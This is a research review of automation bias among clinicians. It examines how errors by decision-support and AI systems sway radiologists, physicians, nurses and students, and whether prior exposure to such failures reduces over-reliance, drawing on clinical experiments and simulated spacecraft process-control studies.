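# Whether seeing automated systems fail makes clinicians less prone to automation bias, and how far the effect carries over

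## What automation bias is, and what counts as exposure and as transfer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medicine, where clinicians use decision-support systems. These are software, with or without artificial intelligence, that gives a clinician an alert, a diagnosis or a recommendation on a case. In *Automation bias*, a systematic review focused on health care, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) found that most studies report better overall performance with such software. But when the software is wrong, automation bias can lead clinicians to accept the error. One proposed remedy is to let clinicians experience such errors so that they will check more afterwards. Whether this works depends a good deal on what counts as exposure to an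 error, and on how far from the original error the benefit is measured.

One medication incident illustrates most of what the terms in this section need to cover. A patient admitted to hospital with new seizures had a handwritten order for Dilantin, a brand of the anti-seizure drug phenytoin. A member of the pharmacy staff typed "DIL" into the pharmacy computer, was interrupted, and on returning ordered 300 mg of diltiazem, a heart drug, instead. A nurse on the ward had copied the order correctly onto the medication record. A second nurse, fetching the evening's drugs, saw that the record and the screen of the automated dispensing cabinet disagreed, and believed the screen. Patient Safety Solutions (2016) recounts the incident in *ISMP Canada*, drawing on a bulletin from the Canadian medication-safety body of that name. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* adds that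 staff found the mistake only the next morning, when the patient's blood pressure and heart rate had dropped.

The second nurse made a commission error, which means following a wrong recommendation. The same error occurs with software that offers a diagnosis, which is more clearly a recommendation than an order passed on by a dispensing cabinet. *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* reviewed electrocardiograms (ECGs) that a computer had read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and found the reading wrong in 382 of 1,085 patients. For 92 of the 382 (24%), the physician who had ordered the ECG did not correct the reading, and 39 patients received inappropriate treatment, including anti-arrhythmic drugs and anticoagulants.

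Verification means looking up the information needed to tell whether a recommendation is right. On the ward, that information was the prescriber's original order. The nurse could see the contradiction but still did not check the order. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines a commission error strictly, as following wrong advice despite having contradictory information, and the nurse's error fits even that definition. Most experiments use a looser definition that also includes following wrong advice without checking it.

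An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Patient Safety Solutions describes a near miss of this kind. A physician misread "U-100", a label for insulin concentration, as a dose of 100 units. The pharmacy software had no dose limits for insulin, so it gave no warning. The nurse found the dose surprisingly high, but the barcodes on the wristband and the drug matched the electronic record, and she injected it. After the injection, she felt uneasy and checked the dose against the patient's records, which showed that his dose before admission had been 10 units. She gave glucose in time.

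Complacency is checking or monitoring an automated system less than its reliability warrants, so checking a very reliable system only occasionally may be sensible rather than complacent. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and when they are at the end of a shift. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments across fields, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping, with attention central to both. Still, one can occur without the other. The nurse with the diltiazem was attentive enough to spot the mismatch but trusted the wrong source, so an experience that teaches people to check more often might not have helped.

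### How researchers measure it

The simplest measure of automation bias is the share of wrong recommendations that people follow. Researchers usually obtain it with planted errors, which are wrong outputs that they (or trainers) insert deliberately. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a study in which Dratsch and colleagues did this with 27 radiologists reading mammograms. The measure can include errors that the software did not cause, because a participant may have held the same wrong answer before the advice appeared, as Goddard (2012) points out in *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, the doctoral thesis behind the published review.

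*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) measured the size of this problem in an experiment with 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree at Australian universities. Each student was given nine prescribing scenarios, and each scenario listed several drugs, one of which was dangerous for that patient. In three scenarios the alerts were correct, in three there were no alerts, and in three the system gave no alert for the dangerous drug and a false alert for a safe one. A student could therefore make both an omission error and a commission error in a single faulty scenario.

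With the faulty system, the students missed the dangerous drug 77.8% of the time, compared with 49.1% when they had no alerts. The faulty system therefore accounts for about 29 percentage points, and the students' limited knowledge for the rest. The gap was larger for commission errors, at 57 points, with students leaving out the safe drug in 64.3% of cases after a false alert and in 7.4% without one. A raw count of how often people follow wrong advice is therefore a fair guide to automation bias when they seldom make that mistake unprompted, but a poor one when the task is hard. Readers can't tell which situation applies unless the study includes an unaided comparison.

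Another measure, which Goddard regards as the clearest, is how often people reverse a correct first judgement after consulting the system. The clinician answers unaided, sees the output, and answers again. In Friedman's 1999 study, clinicians who consulted diagnostic software changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 12% of cases and a right one to a wrong one in 6%. Four studies of this design found reversals of correct answers in 6% to 11% of cases. The highest figure comes from McKibbon's 2006 study, in which physicians answered questions using electronic resources they had chosen themselves, so it is doubtful that all of those reversals were automation bias.

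These percentages sound small partly because the denominator is every case, including those where the clinician had no correct answer to abandon. In Westbrook's 2005 study, clinicians answered 29% of questions correctly before using an information system and 50% afterwards, but in 7% of cases they abandoned a correct answer, which is roughly a quarter of the answers that were right to begin with. Counting reversals also misses clinicians who had no view yet but would have reached the right answer if they hadn't seen the output first. And while the computer's reading often arrives with the tracing on a real ward, asking clinicians to commit to an answer first changes the bias being measured, because they have then already done some of the thinking it would have displaced.

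A third approach is to measure the share of relevant information that people look up, regardless of what they decide. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) did this for the same 120 students, leaving out the scenarios with interruptions. A log recorded which drug entries each student opened in the drug reference and for how long. Where students used the reference, they spent 34% of their time in it when there were no alerts, 27% with incorrect alerts and 18% with correct ones. Students who never opened the relevant entry made more errors when the alerts were incorrect.

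However, students can look something up without taking it in, which human-factors researchers call looking but not seeing. About 46% of the students who opened the entry contradicting a false alert still followed the alert. The log also can't show when a student who knows the drug well checks the alert from memory. And looking things up less is not always a fault. When the alerts were correct, students in the full experiment missed only 8.3% of the dangerous drugs, so they lost little by checking less. Verification data are most informative when reported with the decisions and the reliability of the system in question.

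### The estimate of a 26% higher risk

The most often quoted figure on automation bias comes from a review by Goddard and colleagues (published online in 2011, usually cited as 2012). They pooled studies that compared decisions made after wrong computer output with decisions made without it, and found that the wrong output raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%. According to Goddard's thesis, the search returned 13,821 records, which yielded 74 eligible studies from health care, aviation and other fields, but only four of those were similar enough to combine.

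Three of the four studies concerned ECGs. Hillson gave physicians ten written cases with tracings, and half of them also received a computer report. Tsai had 30 physicians read tracings with and without the computer's interpretation. Southern tested how computer misreadings affected hospital physicians, including residents. In the fourth study, Sowan had nurses try to detect errors in drug infusions for children, using either computer-generated or handwritten orders.

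| Study | Participants | Errors with the computer's output | Errors in the control condition | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson 1995 | Physicians | 55 of 63 | 40 of 57 | 1.24 (1.02–1.51) |
| Tsai 2003 | Physicians | 93 of 180 | 78 of 180 | 1.19 (0.96–1.48) |
| Sowan 2006 | Nurses | 38 of 72 | 29 of 72 | 1.31 (0.92–1.87) |
| Southern 2009 | Physicians | 45 of 112 | 25 of 98 | 1.57 (1.05–2.37) |
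| Pooled | | 231 of 427 | 172 of 407 | 1.26 (1.11–1.44) |

The 26% is a relative increase. Participants made the wrong decision 54% of the time with the wrong output and 42% of the time without it, a difference of about 12 decisions in every hundred. Errors were more common with the wrong output in all four studies, though two of the results, taken alone, were also consistent with no effect.

The pooled estimate is tentative. The three ECG studies carry 87% of the weight, so it mostly describes one kind of software from the 1990s and 2000s. Sowan's nurses were comparing two order formats more than they were receiving advice. The calculation also counts decisions rather than people. Tsai's 30 physicians made 360 of the 834 decisions, and because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other, the true uncertainty is probably wider than the reported interval. Goddard called the analysis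 "small, indicative". It is decent evidence that wrong output does harm, but not evidence about whether clinicians who have seen such output before suffer less harm, because it only compares having the output with not having it.

### Four experiences that all pass for training

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. That is a broad conclusion, and "training" can mean at least four different things.

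Exposure means first-hand experience of a system's error. Doctors whose hospital tells them that ECG software sometimes reports atrial fibrillation that isn't there have received information, which doesn't count as exposure. In the prescribing experiment, Lyell and colleagues told students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check. The students still followed nearly two-thirds of the false alerts. This doesn't show that the warning had no effect, because there was no unwarned group for comparison.

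Doctors may also see the software misread a tracing and then learn from a cardiologist or an answer sheet that the reading was false. Without that feedback, they learn of the error only if they notice it themselves. The medical students met a faulty system in three of nine scenarios and were debriefed after the last one. As far as a student who dropped a safe drug because of a false alert could tell, the system had just prevented a mistake. If that taught her anything, it was probably to trust the alerts more. Years of routine work with a decision-support system may include many such unnoticed errors, so length of experience is a poor measure of exposure.

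Finally, the doctor may accept the false reading, act on it, and learn afterwards that it was wrong. The doctor then learns something about their own judgement as well as about the software, and this lesson plausibly lasts longer. Its effect is hard to study because people who fall for an error differ from people who catch it, perhaps in knowledge or care, so a later comparison of the two groups can't separate the effect of the mistake from those differences. A clean test has to randomly assign people to encounter the error or not.

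ISMP Canada recommended that hospitals discuss the limits and past errors of automated systems with staff, and separately suggested letting trainees experience failures during training. Goddard proposes that experience might help either by teaching people how reliable a system really is or by making them aware of the risk of accepting wrong information, which would prompt them to verify when they are unsure. These effects may not carry over equally far, because a better sense of one product's reliability is knowledge about that product, while a habit of verifying could in principle apply to any system.

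### How far an effect can carry

Transfer is an effect of exposure that extends to errors, functions, systems, tasks or times other than those of the exposure. For the doctor who has seen one false reading of atrial fibrillation, the steps from near to far transfer are roughly as follows.

1. The same kind of error on a new case: the software reports atrial fibrillation falsely in another patient.
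2. Another kind of error from the same system: the software overlooks a rhythm disturbance that is really there.
3. Another system: a prescribing program raises a false alert.
4. Unaided work: the doctor reads tracings with no software.
5. The same task weeks later.

The order of these steps rests on common sense, and nobody has measured the distances between them, but a result for one step should still not be treated as a result for the next. The step from the same kind of error to another kind is larger than it looks, because many systems do two jobs. Their alarm function signals that something is wrong, and their diagnostic function indicates what is wrong and what to do about it. Some experiments vary the two separately. Even within the alarm function, people respond both to alarms and to their absence. Goddard, drawing on Dixon's 2006 work, distinguishes compliance, which is how people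 respond when the automation signals a need for action, from reliance in a narrow sense, which is how they respond when it signals that all is well. A false alarm gives people a direct reason to doubt alarms, but a much weaker reason to look for problems when there is no alarm, which they must do to avoid an omission error.

A test of transfer also has to include correct advice, because clinicians can err by rejecting it (under-reliance) as well as by accepting wrong advice (over-reliance). If researchers counted only the wrong recommendations, a doctor who distrusted every computer after a bad experience would score well on the first three steps, even though some patients would go without treatment they needed. Unaided work is a separate case because there is no advice to resist. If performance improves there, the doctor may be looking harder at tracings, or the training may simply have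 included more practice in reading them.

Time is a factor in all the other steps, because researchers can retest any of them after a delay. During that delay, a clinician who goes back to work after a training session will see mostly correct outputs. Patient Safety Solutions notes that some studies suggest people become less vigilant towards a technology as they grow familiar with it. A test on the afternoon of the training measures the effect before any of this has happened.

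## Studies that gave clinicians wrong advice

Much of the clinical evidence on automation bias comes from experiments that mix wrong advice with right advice and count how often clinicians follow the wrong advice. Researchers designed these experiments to measure harm, but participants meet several errors in one sitting, sometimes a dozen or more, so the experiments might also show whether people become more careful as they meet more errors. That would require participants to find out which advice was wrong, and researchers to compare responses to early and later errors. None of the studies below reports telling participants about an error during the task, and only one comes close to comparing early and later responses.

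### The mammography experiment

The biggest effect appeared in mammography. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, which guides follow-up care. Each image came with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers controlled which suggestions were wrong. Every suggestion was right for the first 10 mammograms, which served as a training set, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

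| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

On average, an inexperienced reader got between two and three of the 12 misleading cases right, and a very experienced reader got between five and six. The very experienced readers averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a news item from RSNA, the North American radiology society that publishes the journal.

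The drop probably overstates the harm done by wrong advice. Every reading came with a suggestion, and the correct ones likely helped readers do better than they would have alone, so the drop also includes the loss of that help. Still, a fall to 20% is hard to explain unless readers were adopting many of the wrong categories suggested to them.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the 10 correct suggestions at the start as a way of establishing the system's credibility. They probably worked, since readers starting on the main set had not yet had a reason to doubt the system. The sequence is realistic, because a hospital is unlikely to keep using software that fails in its first week. But a test of exposure needs a group that sees wrong suggestions first, and this study had none, so it can't show whether an early bad experience helps.

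The readers also probably missed most of the errors. Neither the abstract nor RSNA's account mentions telling them which suggestions were wrong. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports that the inexperienced readers rated the system's accuracy at a median of 9 out of 10, and their own skill with BI-RADS at 2. The suggestions were right for 38 of the 50 mammograms (76%), and for only 70% of the main set. If the readers gave these ratings at the end of the session, the 12 errors had done little to lower their opinion of the system.

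### The size of the harm in other tasks

Researchers in Rhode Island made a cleaner comparison with chest radiographs, because the same radiologists read the same images with and without advice. Six radiologists with 1 to 14 years of experience read 90 images in each of four sessions and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. The first session had no AI. In the other three, a sham AI labelled every image normal or abnormal. It mislabelled the same 12 images each time, marking 8 from patients without cancer as abnormal and 4 from patients with cancer as normal. The analysis left out one radiologist who had not fully believed the cover story.

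On the four mislabelled cancers, the remaining five radiologists failed to request a scan 2.7% of the time when they read alone and 20.7% to 33.0% of the time with the AI. On the eight false alarms, they requested a needless scan 51.4% of the time alone and 80.5% to 86.0% with the AI. The AI's wrong advice therefore raised the error rate by 18 to 30 percentage points for missed cancers and 29 to 35 for needless scans. These increases are much smaller than the drop among Dratsch's inexperienced readers, but they are measured against unaided reading, so good advice doesn't inflate them as it did that drop.

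Before one session of this experiment, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's results would not be saved for the evaluation, to simulate deleting them from the patient's file. The radiologists then went along with 80.5% of the AI's false alarms, slightly fewer than the 86.0% they accepted when the results would stay on record. Some of them may have followed advice they doubted because they didn't want a record of having disagreed with it, and seeing the system fail would do little to change that motive.

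AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports similar rates from an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, who also deliberately gave radiologists wrong AI advice. The radiologists followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36%) when the advice came first. When they had read the image before seeing the advice, they abandoned a correct first impression to follow it in 61 of 180 cases (34%). Committing to an answer first seems to have offered little protection, although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. A version of the AI that explained its output roughly halved both rates.

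Other researchers have used the mistakes of working AI systems instead of planting errors. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 10 readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years of experience. They read 60 mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI product that marks and scores suspicious regions. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the product missed and 14 images of women without cancer on which it marked something. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% when reading alone to 39% with the AI.

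When the AI raised false alarms, however, the readers did better than they had alone. Their specificity, the share of cancer-free cases they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which six of the 10 readers marked a suspicious spot when they read alone, but only two did so with the AI. The AI had put three marks on that image, with scores of only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers. Both results could also have occurred because the readers became less willing to recall women in the second round, which would make them miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. No group read the set twice without AI, so the study can't rule this out.

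The eye-tracking data are weak evidence about how hard readers were looking, because the differences were so small. On the missed cancers, readers fixated 0.44 times per second with the AI and 0.47 times without it. Average fixations also shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, but this was on the false alarms according to the abstract and on the missed cancers according to AuntMinnie.

In pathology, the harm was smaller. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 people who work with pathology samples, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. The AI was highly accurate on about half the images and often well off on the others. Direct DNA sequencing of a tumour requires at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted how often participants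 crossed that mark. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, participants moved to the AI's side of the mark, and 38 of those moves (7% of all assisted estimates) turned a right answer into a wrong one. A ten-second countdown did not change how often this happened, but the wrong estimates were further from the truth (28 percentage points off, against 19 without the countdown).

The 7% may include some changes that the AI didn't cause. An expert who estimates 24% one day could easily estimate 27% two weeks later, and the study had no second unaided round to show how often that happens. On average, participants' estimates were also closer to the true percentages with the AI than without it.

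Clinicians may make the same error as an automated system even without seeing its advice, and a study of simulated consultations shows how much this baseline can matter. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro had 13 family physicians in Madrid each hold 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In a random selection of these, an assistant listened in and displayed likely diagnoses. Its leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 assisted consultations, and the physician's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of them (57%). The assistant also ran during the unassisted consultations, with its suggestions hidden. It was wrong in 47 of those, and the physician reached the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of them (40%).

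Much of what looks like obedience is physicians and software making the same mistake on the same hard case. After adjustment, the difference was 17 percentage points (95% interval −3 to 37), which is compatible with either no effect or a large one. The physicians' overall accuracy improved with the assistant. Their top three diagnoses included the correct one in 75% of consultations, against 62% without it. The paper lists the assistant's manufacturer among its affiliations, though the scoring was blind and the data are public.

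### Whether participants learned which advice was wrong

The table below sets out what each study reports about feedback and about the order of the cases.

| Study | Participants | Wrong advice | Feedback on errors | Analysis by case order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | Planted, 12 of 50 images | None mentioned in the abstract | None mentioned in the abstract |
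| Chest-radiograph experiment | 6 radiologists | Planted, 12 of 90 images, three times | Debriefing after the last session | None |
| Lyell and colleagues | 120 medical students | Planted, 3 of 9 scenarios | Debriefing after the last scenario | None |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology staff | The AI's own errors | None described | None |
| Taib and colleagues | 10 mammogram readers | The AI's own errors, 28 of 60 images | None mentioned in the abstract | None mentioned in the abstract |
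| Cusacovich and colleagues | 13 family physicians | The AI's own errors, 51 of 140 consultations | None described | Of diagnostic accuracy only |

Researchers have good reason to hold back the answers, because feedback partway through would change how participants treat the remaining cases and make it harder to measure how much harm a wrong suggestion does. Some designs also leave little room for feedback. In the consultation study, the judges scored the diagnoses only after the last consultation had ended.

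Participants could still discover errors themselves, but how easily depends on the task. Students in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues could open a drug reference with one click, and were told to believe it if it disagreed with an alert. Those who overrode a false alert had to give a reason, and many cited the reference. One wrote that it listed no interaction. These students were fully exposed to the system's failure, because they had caught the error and seen the evidence for it.

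A radiologist has no such reference. If she thinks an image is normal and the AI marks it as suspicious, she knows only that they disagree. She may conclude that the AI is unreliable or that she has overlooked something, and a reader who rates her own skill at 2 out of 10 will probably assume she missed something. Errors are even harder to notice when she and the AI both overlook a cancer, because nothing seems unusual. She could miss 14 cancers this way in one sitting and learn nothing from them.

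Overriding an alert doesn't prove that a student had caught an error, though. The same students also overrode some correct alerts, often because the patient regularly took the drug or because it treated the condition in question. Some had trouble telling correct alerts from incorrect ones. A student who dismisses a correct alert may wrongly believe that the system has failed.

### Whether reliance fell as the errors accumulated

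An obvious test is to compare how often people follow the first wrong recommendation they meet with how often they follow the third or the tenth. Cusacovich and colleagues came closest, testing whether the assistant's effect changed over each physician's 20 consultations. The benefit tended to be larger in later consultations, but the trend could easily be due to chance (an odds ratio of 2.05 for each standard deviation of case position, with an interval from 0.82 to 5.40).

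This analysis measures diagnostic accuracy over all cases, which is only loosely related to the question. If the physicians had come to distrust all of the assistant's suggestions, its benefit should have shrunk, and there is no sign that it did. If the benefit did grow, the physicians could have become better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, but they could just as well have followed all suggestions more readily, which improves accuracy as long as the assistant is right more often than not. The public data could be used to examine only the consultations with a wrong suggestion, but each physician had about four of those, too few to reveal a moderate trend.

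The prescribing experiment offers better material. Its scenarios came in random order, so comparing each student's first faulty scenario with the third would be straightforward, but Lyell and colleagues don't report this comparison. The comparison would be most informative for students who had looked up the drug and seen that the alert was false, since the others had little to learn from.

Radiologists in the chest-radiograph experiment may have come to rely less on the AI, though the researchers explain the result differently. In one session, the AI also drew a box around the suspicious region whenever it labelled an image abnormal. The radiologists missed fewer of the four mislabelled cancers in that session (20.7%) than in the matching session without boxes (33.0%), even though the AI had labelled those four images "normal" and so drew no boxes on them. The researchers suggest that boxes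 on other images saved effort, which left more attention for these four. However, the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the four images for the fourth time and getting wrong advice on them for the third. Growing caution or familiarity with the images would produce the same result.

This result is weak evidence. With five radiologists and four cancers, each session included only 20 decisions about cancers, and the whole difference comes from two or three of them. For false alarms, the last session was no better than the one in which the AI's results would not be saved. The sessions were also nearly four months apart on average, and the researchers presented the AI as a different program each time, so a radiologist who distrusted one program had less reason to distrust the next.

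Even a clear decline in reliance over a session could come from practice at the task or familiarity with the display. Fatigue might instead push reliance up and hide a real gain in caution. To separate these effects from that of the errors, researchers would need a second group that worked through as many cases with only correct advice and then faced the same wrong recommendations at the end, and none of these studies had one.

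### Experience in the job is not experience of the errors

Among clinicians who read images, those with more experience were less swayed by wrong advice. When the suggested BI-RADS category was too high, Dratsch and colleagues found an average bias score of 4.0 among inexperienced readers, 2.4 among moderately experienced ones and 1.2 among the very experienced. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries on brain scans. When the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without the AI.

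Thirty readings are too few to establish that experienced readers are immune to automation bias, as that last result suggests, and other evidence is against it. Dratsch's very experienced readers got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The screening readers in the eye-tracking study had a median of 14 years' experience, and their sensitivity still fell by 32 points on the cancers that the AI missed.

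The advantage of experienced readers is weak evidence that seeing software fail reduces automation bias. Experienced readers have had more time to see failures, but these studies sorted people by experience in their field, which is a poor measure of how many they had seen. Greater skill at reading the images would explain the advantage just as well, because readers who are sure of what they see have less need of the software's suggestion.

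The pathology data fit that explanation. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it), and participants averaged about 0.5. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale of professional experience, so it was about 0.18 lower for participants with over 15 years than for those with under five, though only two people were in the latter group. Participants who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less. But the scale covers good advice as well as bad, and the researchers note that experienced staff may underuse the AI when it is right. Formal knowledge about AI is a separate factor, and *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy still followed wrong advice.

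The mammography experiment could become a randomised test of exposure with fairly few changes. Half of the radiologists would start with the original 10 correct suggestions, while the other half would start with a set that included a few wrong ones and learn afterwards which they were. Everyone would then read the same 40 mammograms. The analysis would cover the 28 correct suggestions as well as the 12 wrong ones, in case the radiologists who had seen errors had simply started ignoring the suggestions. Researchers have run similar experiments in process control, with engineering students instead of clinicians.

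## Experiments in which operators met failures beforehand

Dietrich Manzey, a psychologist at the Berlin Institute of Technology, and his colleagues ran the process-control experiments. Engineering students operated a simulated spacecraft, so applying the results to clinicians means extrapolating to different people doing different work. Unlike the clinical studies, the experiments compared participants who met a failure of the automated system early on with participants who did not. Both groups later received the same wrong advice.

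### The simulated life-support system

The simulator, AutoCAMS, represents a space cabin in which automatic subsystems control oxygen, nitrogen (and with it cabin pressure), carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) describe it in detail in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*.

1. A fault develops in the oxygen or nitrogen supply. A valve may leak, for instance, or a sensor may stop working properly.
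2. A red alarm lights up, a clock starts counting the seconds, and an automated aid displays a diagnosis.
3. The student can check the diagnosis against the raw data, which consist of tank levels, gas flows and graphs of recent readings. Each item stays hidden until the student clicks on it, and disappears again after 10 seconds.
4. The student sends a repair order, either for the fault the aid has named or for a different one. The repair takes 60 seconds.
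5. If the order was right, the alarm turns green. If it was wrong, the alarm stays red, and someone has to control the subsystem by hand until a correct repair is complete.

Two side tasks take up some of the student's attention: recording the carbon dioxide level every minute, and clicking as fast as possible on an icon that appears about twice a minute.

Checking a diagnosis takes some effort but gives a definite answer. Two to four readings can confirm or refute most diagnoses, although for the most complex faults the student also has to adjust the system and see how it responds. The researchers worked out in advance which readings each diagnosis required, so they could measure verification as the share of those readings a student opened before acting. In this respect, the task is closer to the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues than to reading mammograms.

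The students also knew the task well, having spent about four hours learning to find and manage faults by hand before they used the aid. In the first of the two experiments in the 2012 paper, which had 56 students, 14 worked without an aid, and 13 of them diagnosed the critical fault correctly. The other 42 used an aid that gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row and then misdiagnosed this same fault. Eighteen of these students (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. The aid came in three versions that did different amounts of the student's work, but the number of errors did not differ significantly between them. None of these students had seen the aid fail before, so the 43% is an example of how often well-trained people can follow wrong advice when a reliable system fails for the first time.

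### False diagnoses during training

In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey reported an experiment with 24 participants that tested whether exposure to a diagnostic aid's failures would help. They had presented what appears to be the same experiment at a conference in 2006, so it is safest to count the participants only once. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, summarises the conference version. During training, one group received some false diagnoses from the aid, while the other was only told that the aid might fail. In the later test, the group that had received false diagnoses checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly.

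The comparison group had also been warned, so the extra checking reflects the added effect of experiencing failures, not the combined effect of the experience and the warning.

There is much less evidence on commission errors. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, which would be five of 24 people. If the two groups were the same size, the difference between them would have been clearly distinguishable from chance only if all five people were in the same group.

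The participants who made this error had generally checked less than the others, and few of those who had looked up everything they needed made it. More checking would therefore plausibly mean fewer errors. But people who check thoroughly may also understand the system better, which would partly explain the link between checking and errors. The researchers needed more participants to find out whether exposure to failures prevents errors.

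### One early failure among 88 students

In 2010, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey reported a larger experiment in *Misuse of automation*. The second experiment in the 2012 paper has the same design, results, and numbers of men and women, so the two publications evidently describe the same 88 students.

The students practised by hand on the first day and had to pass a test on the second. On the third day they met the aid, which gave only correct diagnoses while they tried it out. The researchers told all of them that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that they should always check its diagnosis before confirming it. The aid was the most automated version, which carried out the whole repair once the student had confirmed the diagnosis.

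The researchers then randomly assigned the students to four groups. For two groups, the aid misdiagnosed the first fault of the session. For the other two, it started with correct diagnoses. In each pair, one group then received 5 correct diagnoses over half an hour, and the other received 20 over two hours. Every session ended with a wrong diagnosis, and the researchers counted how many students followed it. All the students expected five half-hour blocks, so they could not tell when the last fault was coming.

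| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Errors without an earlier failure | Errors after one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 (27%) | 0 of 22 (0%) |
| 20 | 3 of 22 (14%) | 2 of 22 (9%) |
| Both combined | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

A single early failure lowered the rate of commission errors by 16 percentage points (95% interval roughly 2 to 30). This is a relative reduction of nearly 80%, but the data are compatible with anything from 3% to 95%. Reichenbach and colleagues report a p-value below 0.03. An exact test, which is better suited to such small counts, gives a value just under 0.05, and one more error among the exposed students would have raised it above 0.05. The experiment is good evidence that exposure helped these students, but its estimate of the size of the effect is imprecise.

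The first failure was also unusually easy to recognize. Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had seen the readings that contradicted it, and students who accepted it would have seen the alarm stay red after the repair. Either way, they could learn within a minute or so that the aid had been wrong. Neither paper reports how many students accepted the first wrong diagnosis, so it's unclear whether students learn more from being fooled than from catching the error.

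What the students learned is also uncertain. Students who saw the aid fail on the very first fault could reasonably expect more failures in the same session, and may have checked more for that reason without becoming more careful in general. They had also practised one case in which the readings contradicted the aid, which may have improved their skill at recognising the next one more than it increased their caution. Neither paper reports whether they became more likely to reject correct diagnoses.

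### Whether the effect lasted two hours

Exposure reduced errors much more in the short sessions than in the long ones, which the combined figures don't show. The reduction was 27 percentage points when only 5 correct diagnoses separated the two failures, but under 5 points, a difference of one student, when 20 did.

The benefit may have faded as the aid kept being right. The gap between the two reductions could also be due to chance, since it rests on a handful of students and isn't statistically significant. Reichenbach and colleagues tested whether the number of correct diagnoses affected errors across all 88 students and found no significant effect. But that test doesn't directly address fading, which would raise errors only among the exposed students. The exposed students' errors did rise, from none to two, while the other students' errors fell from six to three.

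The data on checking suggest the opposite. In the long sessions, students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0% among the others. The exposed students therefore skipped about a third as many readings (2.6% against 8.0%). The difference persisted through all four half-hour blocks with no significant decline. However, the exposed students did not take significantly longer to decide.

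Reichenbach and colleagues conclude that this persistent checking lowered the risk of a commission error. Their figures support that only weakly, because they analysed checking only in the two long-session groups, which made almost the same number of errors at the end (three and two). Most of the benefit was in the short sessions, for which they don't report how much the students checked. There is fairly good evidence that one failure changed checking for two hours, and good evidence that it reduced errors overall, but not that the change in checking caused the reduction in errors.

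Two hours is a short time for clinicians, and the result applies only to near transfer because the final error was of the same kind as the first.

### The two feedback loops

Reichenbach and colleagues propose two opposing feedback loops to explain how experience changes checking. In the first, each time the aid is right, the operator trusts it a little more and eventually puts less effort into checking. As long as the aid stays reliable, checking less does no harm and saves work, which encourages the operator to check even less. The researchers compare this with "learned carelessness", a similar idea from earlier research. The second loop starts with a failure, which lowers trust and makes the operator check more. They expected a single failure to have a much stronger effect than a single success.

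The trust ratings fit this account well. Students rated their trust in the aid on a 10-point scale, and Manzey and colleagues placed the question among 17 others to make its purpose less obvious. In the long-session group with no early failure, trust rose over the first three blocks, then dropped to slightly below its starting level once the aid failed. In the group with an early failure, trust fell sharply at the start and was still visibly lower after five correct diagnoses. It recovered slowly over the next ten but did not reach the other group's level. The second failure lowered it again, but by less than the first. The researchers estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one failure.

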